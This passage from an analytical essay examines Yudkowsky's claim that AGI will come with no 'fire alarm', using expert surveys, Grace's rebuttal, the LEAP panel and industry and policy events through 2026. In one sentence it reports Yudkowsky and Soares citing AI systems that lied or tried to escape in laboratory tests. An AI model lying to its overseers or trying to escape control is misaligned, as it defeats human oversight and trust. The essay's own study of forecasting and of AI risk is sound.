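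A good response rate can reduce bias from who chooses to answer, and averaging helps cancel errors that point in different directions. Neither corrects for a wording that pushes most people the same way. Surveying ten times as many researchers would give more precise average dates for the tasks and occupations questions, but the two dates would probably still be decades apart. The averages may be useful for comparing answers to an unchanged question over time, but they are weak evidence for any particular year of full automation.

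### Wrong forecasts and incoherent ones

A forecast can be badly wrong and still come from a model of progress. In 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years. They also gave it an even chance of solving, within 27 years (by 2050), a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. The second forecast leaves some chance of a much earlier solution, so an early solution doesn't by itself make the forecast unreasonable.

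The two mathematics forecasts were also consistent with each other. Respondents expected publishable theorems before a Millennium Prize solution, which is the only sensible order. Even if both dates are decades too late, they could have come from a clear model of mathematical progress that was too slow. By contrast, the dates for tasks (2047) and occupations (2116) contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong, though the other may turn out to be accurate.

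Yudkowsky accused researchers of having no models, rather than wrong ones. A missed date does little to support this, because a wrong model would explain it at least as well as a missing one. The 69-year wording gap is better evidence, but only to the extent that question order, the missing instruction and misreadings don't explain it.

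## Whether unstable forecasts mean there will be no clear warning

Even if the wording gap shows that researchers have no working model of AI progress, Yudkowsky's forecast also needs a premise that his essay leaves mostly implicit, that an event can work as an alarm only if people already agree on what it implies about how far away AGI is. Without that premise, "researchers have no model" and "there will be no alarm" could each be true without the other.

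### A good model that gives no warning

The 20-sided die from the comments under the essay shows how someone can understand a process fully and still not see the event coming. Suppose everyone knows that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance of still waiting after t years is 0.95^t, which falls to one half when t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95, or about 13.5 years. If AGI hasn't arrived ten years later, the median wait is still about 13.5 years, and it will be the same the day before AGI arrives.

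Researchers who all held this model would never get a warning, even though they could pass every test in the survey. Their answers would be consistent whether the survey team asked for years or for probabilities.

Yudkowsky describes a forecaster much like this. He suspects that the best forecasters of past inventions said "Could be tomorrow, could be decades" whether the invention was a day or decades away. So his case for expecting no warning doesn't depend on researchers having no models.

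Real progress probably isn't this featureless, and some results should change people's estimates, but people with careful models can still disagree about which ones. A long reply to the essay on LessWrong lists several reasonable views on which AGI is decades off and short-term advances barely affect the date. For instance, AGI might need a kind of thinking that machine learning can't produce, in which case a victory at Go would be only weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. One reader objected that a view no achievement can shift is close to unfalsifiable, and that anyone who would move their estimate later after a failure must move it earlier after a success. That is correct as a matter of probability, but the shift can be very small. Researchers with careful but different models could therefore disagree about each new result as much as researchers with no models at all.

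In the constant-chance example, people would still have a good reason to prepare, even though they would get no warning. If the 5% were common knowledge, nobody would look foolish for preparing, so people wouldn't need an alarm to make it socially acceptable.

### Agreeing to act without agreeing on a date

People can also agree that an event calls for action without having any timeline. For example, Yudkowsky says fire alarms are weak evidence of fire, but people who have learned that the bell means "leave" can act on it without estimating the chance of a fire or knowing how fast one spreads. A commenter under the essay pointed out that schools drill this into children, and suggested that people could perhaps be trained to respond the same way to some "semi-arbitrary" advance in AI.

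Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He notes that nobody had proposed a specific alarm for AGI and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave and what work should wait until then. If someone did, he expects the next person would propose something completely different. This may be true, but it is a claim about whether people can agree on a convention. Inconsistent survey answers are poor evidence for it, since governments agree on speed limits and voting ages without a precise theory to justify the exact number.

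Another commenter, Sarah, thought AI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, and she answered his essay point by point. She admitted that when people had pressed her for dates, her guesses had been inconsistent with each other, a problem the survey's forecasts also had. She still had reasons for her view. Performance on benchmarks seemed to improve mainly because researchers used more computing power, AI systems generalized very weakly from one problem to another, and she expected intelligence to need something more "conceptual" than pattern recognition. She was confident that strong AI would not arrive within five to ten years using only ideas published by 2017.

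Sarah therefore had a partial model that ruled out some futures but didn't give a date. Yudkowsky contrasts having wrong models with having no models, and hers doesn't fit well into either category. She also thought his point about hidden leading projects wasn't "probabilistic enough". New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she wouldn't expect if secret research were far ahead.

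But she didn't dispute that there would be no fire alarm. One reader wondered whether a conceptual breakthrough would serve as her alarm, then added that few other people had named the same sign. If researchers are each watching for a different sign, no single sign can alert them all.

### Grace's objection to the whole picture

The most thorough criticism of Yudkowsky's argument is "Beyond Fire Alarms", a 2021 essay by Grace, the survey's lead author. She agrees with about half of what he wrote but doubts that fire alarms free people from group paralysis. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with an alarm ringing, people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. All ten people killed in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store were in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted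 to finish their meals.

Much of this is anecdote, and people who ignore an alarm may be used to drills. But it still counts against the idea that alarms create common knowledge. If people sometimes hear an alarm and stay, you can't infer from hearing one that everyone else now considers it acceptable to leave. Grace thinks alarms work by several more ordinary means. They wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and give people a reason to leave that doesn't rest on their own judgment. In a school or dormitory, an authority may also be angry with anyone who stays. Most of these can work gradually.

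Her view of how people respond to danger differs from Yudkowsky's at nearly every point:

| | Yudkowsky | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| What holds people back | Fear of looking foolish, which they mistake for doubt | Being observed makes people less cautious on average, which slows concern without stopping it |
| What changes before AGI | Very little, so people stay about as uncertain as they are | Evidence and discussion keep building |
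| What an alarm would do | Free people to act | Speed up a process that is already happening |
| What to do | Act despite the uncertainty | Weigh the evidence, correct for a bias toward calm, and make it easier for others to speak |

Grace is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm. She thinks concern normally grows through accumulating evidence, escalating discussion and "brave people calling the problem early". Her examples include climate change, the ozone hole and recombinant DNA, where she knows of no single moment that made worry acceptable. A commenter replied that the lack of alarms is what goes wrong, and gave COVID-19, Chernobyl and global warming as cases where people coordinated badly without one. Grace can accept much of this, since she concedes that the usual process doesn't look clearly up to the challenge and suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late.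 She and the commenter disagree mainly about how much slow, uneven concern can achieve.

Her strongest objection to the step from "no model" to "no alarm" is that people build fire alarms and decide how much smoke should set them off. She jokes about sirens that blare from every building when GPT-7 arrives and stop only once the authorities have checked it. More seriously, she recommends choosing measurable benchmarks in advance and getting authorities to endorse both the benchmarks and the precautions to take when they are met, which can be done without knowing when AGI will arrive.

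Yudkowsky does not appear to have answered Grace directly. The closest he has come is *Will there be warning shots?*, which he and Nate Soares wrote in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that plenty of warning signs have already appeared, including AI systems that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that humanity responded with "a collective shrug". They expect there will never be "expert consensus" on what any single observation means, because developers have an incentive to play down bad news, even to themselves.

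Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that agreement about an event would be enough to produce a good response. COVID-19 made the whole world pay attention to pandemics, but research that makes viruses more dangerous continued "largely unfettered". After the September 11 attacks, the United States responded forcefully, but it did so by toppling the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks and which some officials had already wanted to remove. They conclude that a shock is useful mainly to people who already have a response ready. This conclusion is closer to Grace's view than to the 2017 essay, since it implies that people can improve their response to a warning before it comes.

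### Have experts started to agree?

The forecast would look doubtful if experts now agreed on how to interpret AI progress. The best place to check is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run until 2028. Each month the institute asks forecasting questions of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry. It also asks 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Most of the questions are about events that anyone can later check, and participants explain their answers.

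The experts disagreed widely in the first three rounds. The median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would account for 25% of sales from newly approved US drugs in 2040, but a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. The experts gave a 32% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution, and a 15% chance that it would matter no more than the VCR.

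Profession explained very little of this. The institute compared the expert groups on each question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. The experts also expected slower progress than the heads of the leading companies did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

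One LEAP result shows why the exact wording of a question matters. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked experts what percentage of *panelists* would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the chance the average expert gave that scenario. But an expert could answer "23%" because they were sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel would choose it. Those two experts would expect very different futures. In November 2025 a critic compared the mistake to reading a forecast of 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning an election. The institute corrected its report, which now gives the result as a prediction about what panelists will say.

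The same dispute also exposed a disagreement about what current AI can do, which matters more for the fire alarm argument. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it can plan a family vacation as well as a good travel agent. The critic considered this AGI or close to it. One of the institute's researchers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. If people can't agree on what current systems can do, they will have trouble agreeing on what more advanced systems imply.

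### The forecast against events since 2023

Yudkowsky's more specific predictions were less accurate than his general one. In 2017 he thought that an AI that seemed very smart in conversation would more or less be an AGI already. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it impressed many people in conversation, but Yudkowsky did not consider it an AGI. According to the *Full Transcript* of his early 2023 interview on the Bankless podcast, he thought it was unclear whether ChatGPT was more general than a chimpanzee, and he put the danger from it at zero.

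Yudkowsky had also predicted that any general panic would be unrelated to real timelines, start with a Hollywood movie and focus on fairly trivial dangers. The public reaction of 2023 instead started with a real AI system, and much of it was about extinction. He was right that the timing would be poor. On the Bankless podcast, he called the earlier GPT-3 the big leap and ChatGPT a commercialization of it, so the public reacted to a product more than two years after the advance that made it possible.

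In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *AI #6*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, listed the letter among that week's big events, along with Yudkowsky's Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Yudkowsky wrote there that some people outside the industry, when they first heard about the risk of extinction, said maybe nobody should build AGI, and that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope". At about the same time, he told an interviewer that he had assumed a moratorium had no popular support, and that he might have been wrong. This admission is important because his argument relied on people being too embarrassed to show alarm.

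A second, one-sentence statement followed in May, warning of extinction. *AI #14* praised it as "one very good sentence". Its signatories didn't all mean the same thing by it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, but wrote in Schneier on Security's *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he didn't believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Others rejected the alarm altogether. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the fear of an AI takeover "preposterously ridiculous" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Dispute over threat of extinction posed by artificial intelligence looms over surging industry*, 2023). *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) called 2023 and 2024 "banner years" for technopanics.

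LeCun publicly dismissed the danger, as Yudkowsky had predicted heads of major research groups would. By 2026 most heads of the leading companies were publicly warning of it instead. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Such a letter partly serves as a fire alarm, because each signer can see that a thousand colleagues are worried too.

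The evidence had also become more striking. METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long a skilled person would need for the task, and most of the tasks involve software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. But the report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, and the growing difficulty of measurement is a reason to expect more arguments about the next result.

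In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period resembles the alarm Grace suggested building, with a trigger and a response that people agree on in advance. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage.

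Sacks accused Amodei of self-interest rather than mocking him for being afraid, so the charge doesn't fit Yudkowsky's account of what keeps people quiet. Grace had suggested that once enough people leave the building, leaving and staying become sides, and each side supports its own members. At that point fear of embarrassment no longer explains much of the disagreement.

### Has the alarm sounded?

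These years can be read as a gradual alarm. A commenter wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been wrong and "there was a fire alarm", but allowed that the concern might last only about a year. It lasted longer, and by 2026 it had spread to the people building the systems. Researchers' forecasts for the ESPAI tasks question also moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

The other reading is that the warning signs have grown stronger and people still argue about them. No single event has persuaded both Amodei and Sacks, or brought LEAP's experts close to agreement. *AI #6* says that whatever "blew minds a few months ago is the new normal", and people who keep getting used to new advances may never treat one as decisive.

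The second reading is right about what Yudkowsky literally predicted, since every sign so far has been open to dispute, but the first better describes how people have behaved. In 2017 he expected people to stay in their "present epistemic state" until shortly before AGI arrived. Their willingness to discuss AGI and to act on the possibility has changed a great deal since, so either he was wrong or AGI is very near. Because the essay allows for blatant signs shortly before AGI, its prediction is hard to test while the date of AGI is unknown.

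Yudkowsky's argument would clearly fail if lab heads, governments and prominent skeptics all took an event to mean that AGI was near, each expected the others to say the same, and AGI followed some years later. Researchers could look for such an event now. In 2017 a commenter under the essay proposed asking machine learning researchers what their personal fire alarm would be. LEAP's question about other panelists was a poor way to learn what experts themselves believed, but it would be a good way to extend this proposal. After a major advance, the institute could ask its panelists whether the advance means that AGI is less than five years away, and what share of the panel they expect to say yes.

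If nearly everyone said yes and expected nearly everyone else to, the advance would be close to common knowledge among experts, which would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's forecast. If they said yes but expected most of the others to say no, the panel would be in the same position as the students in the smoke-filled room.
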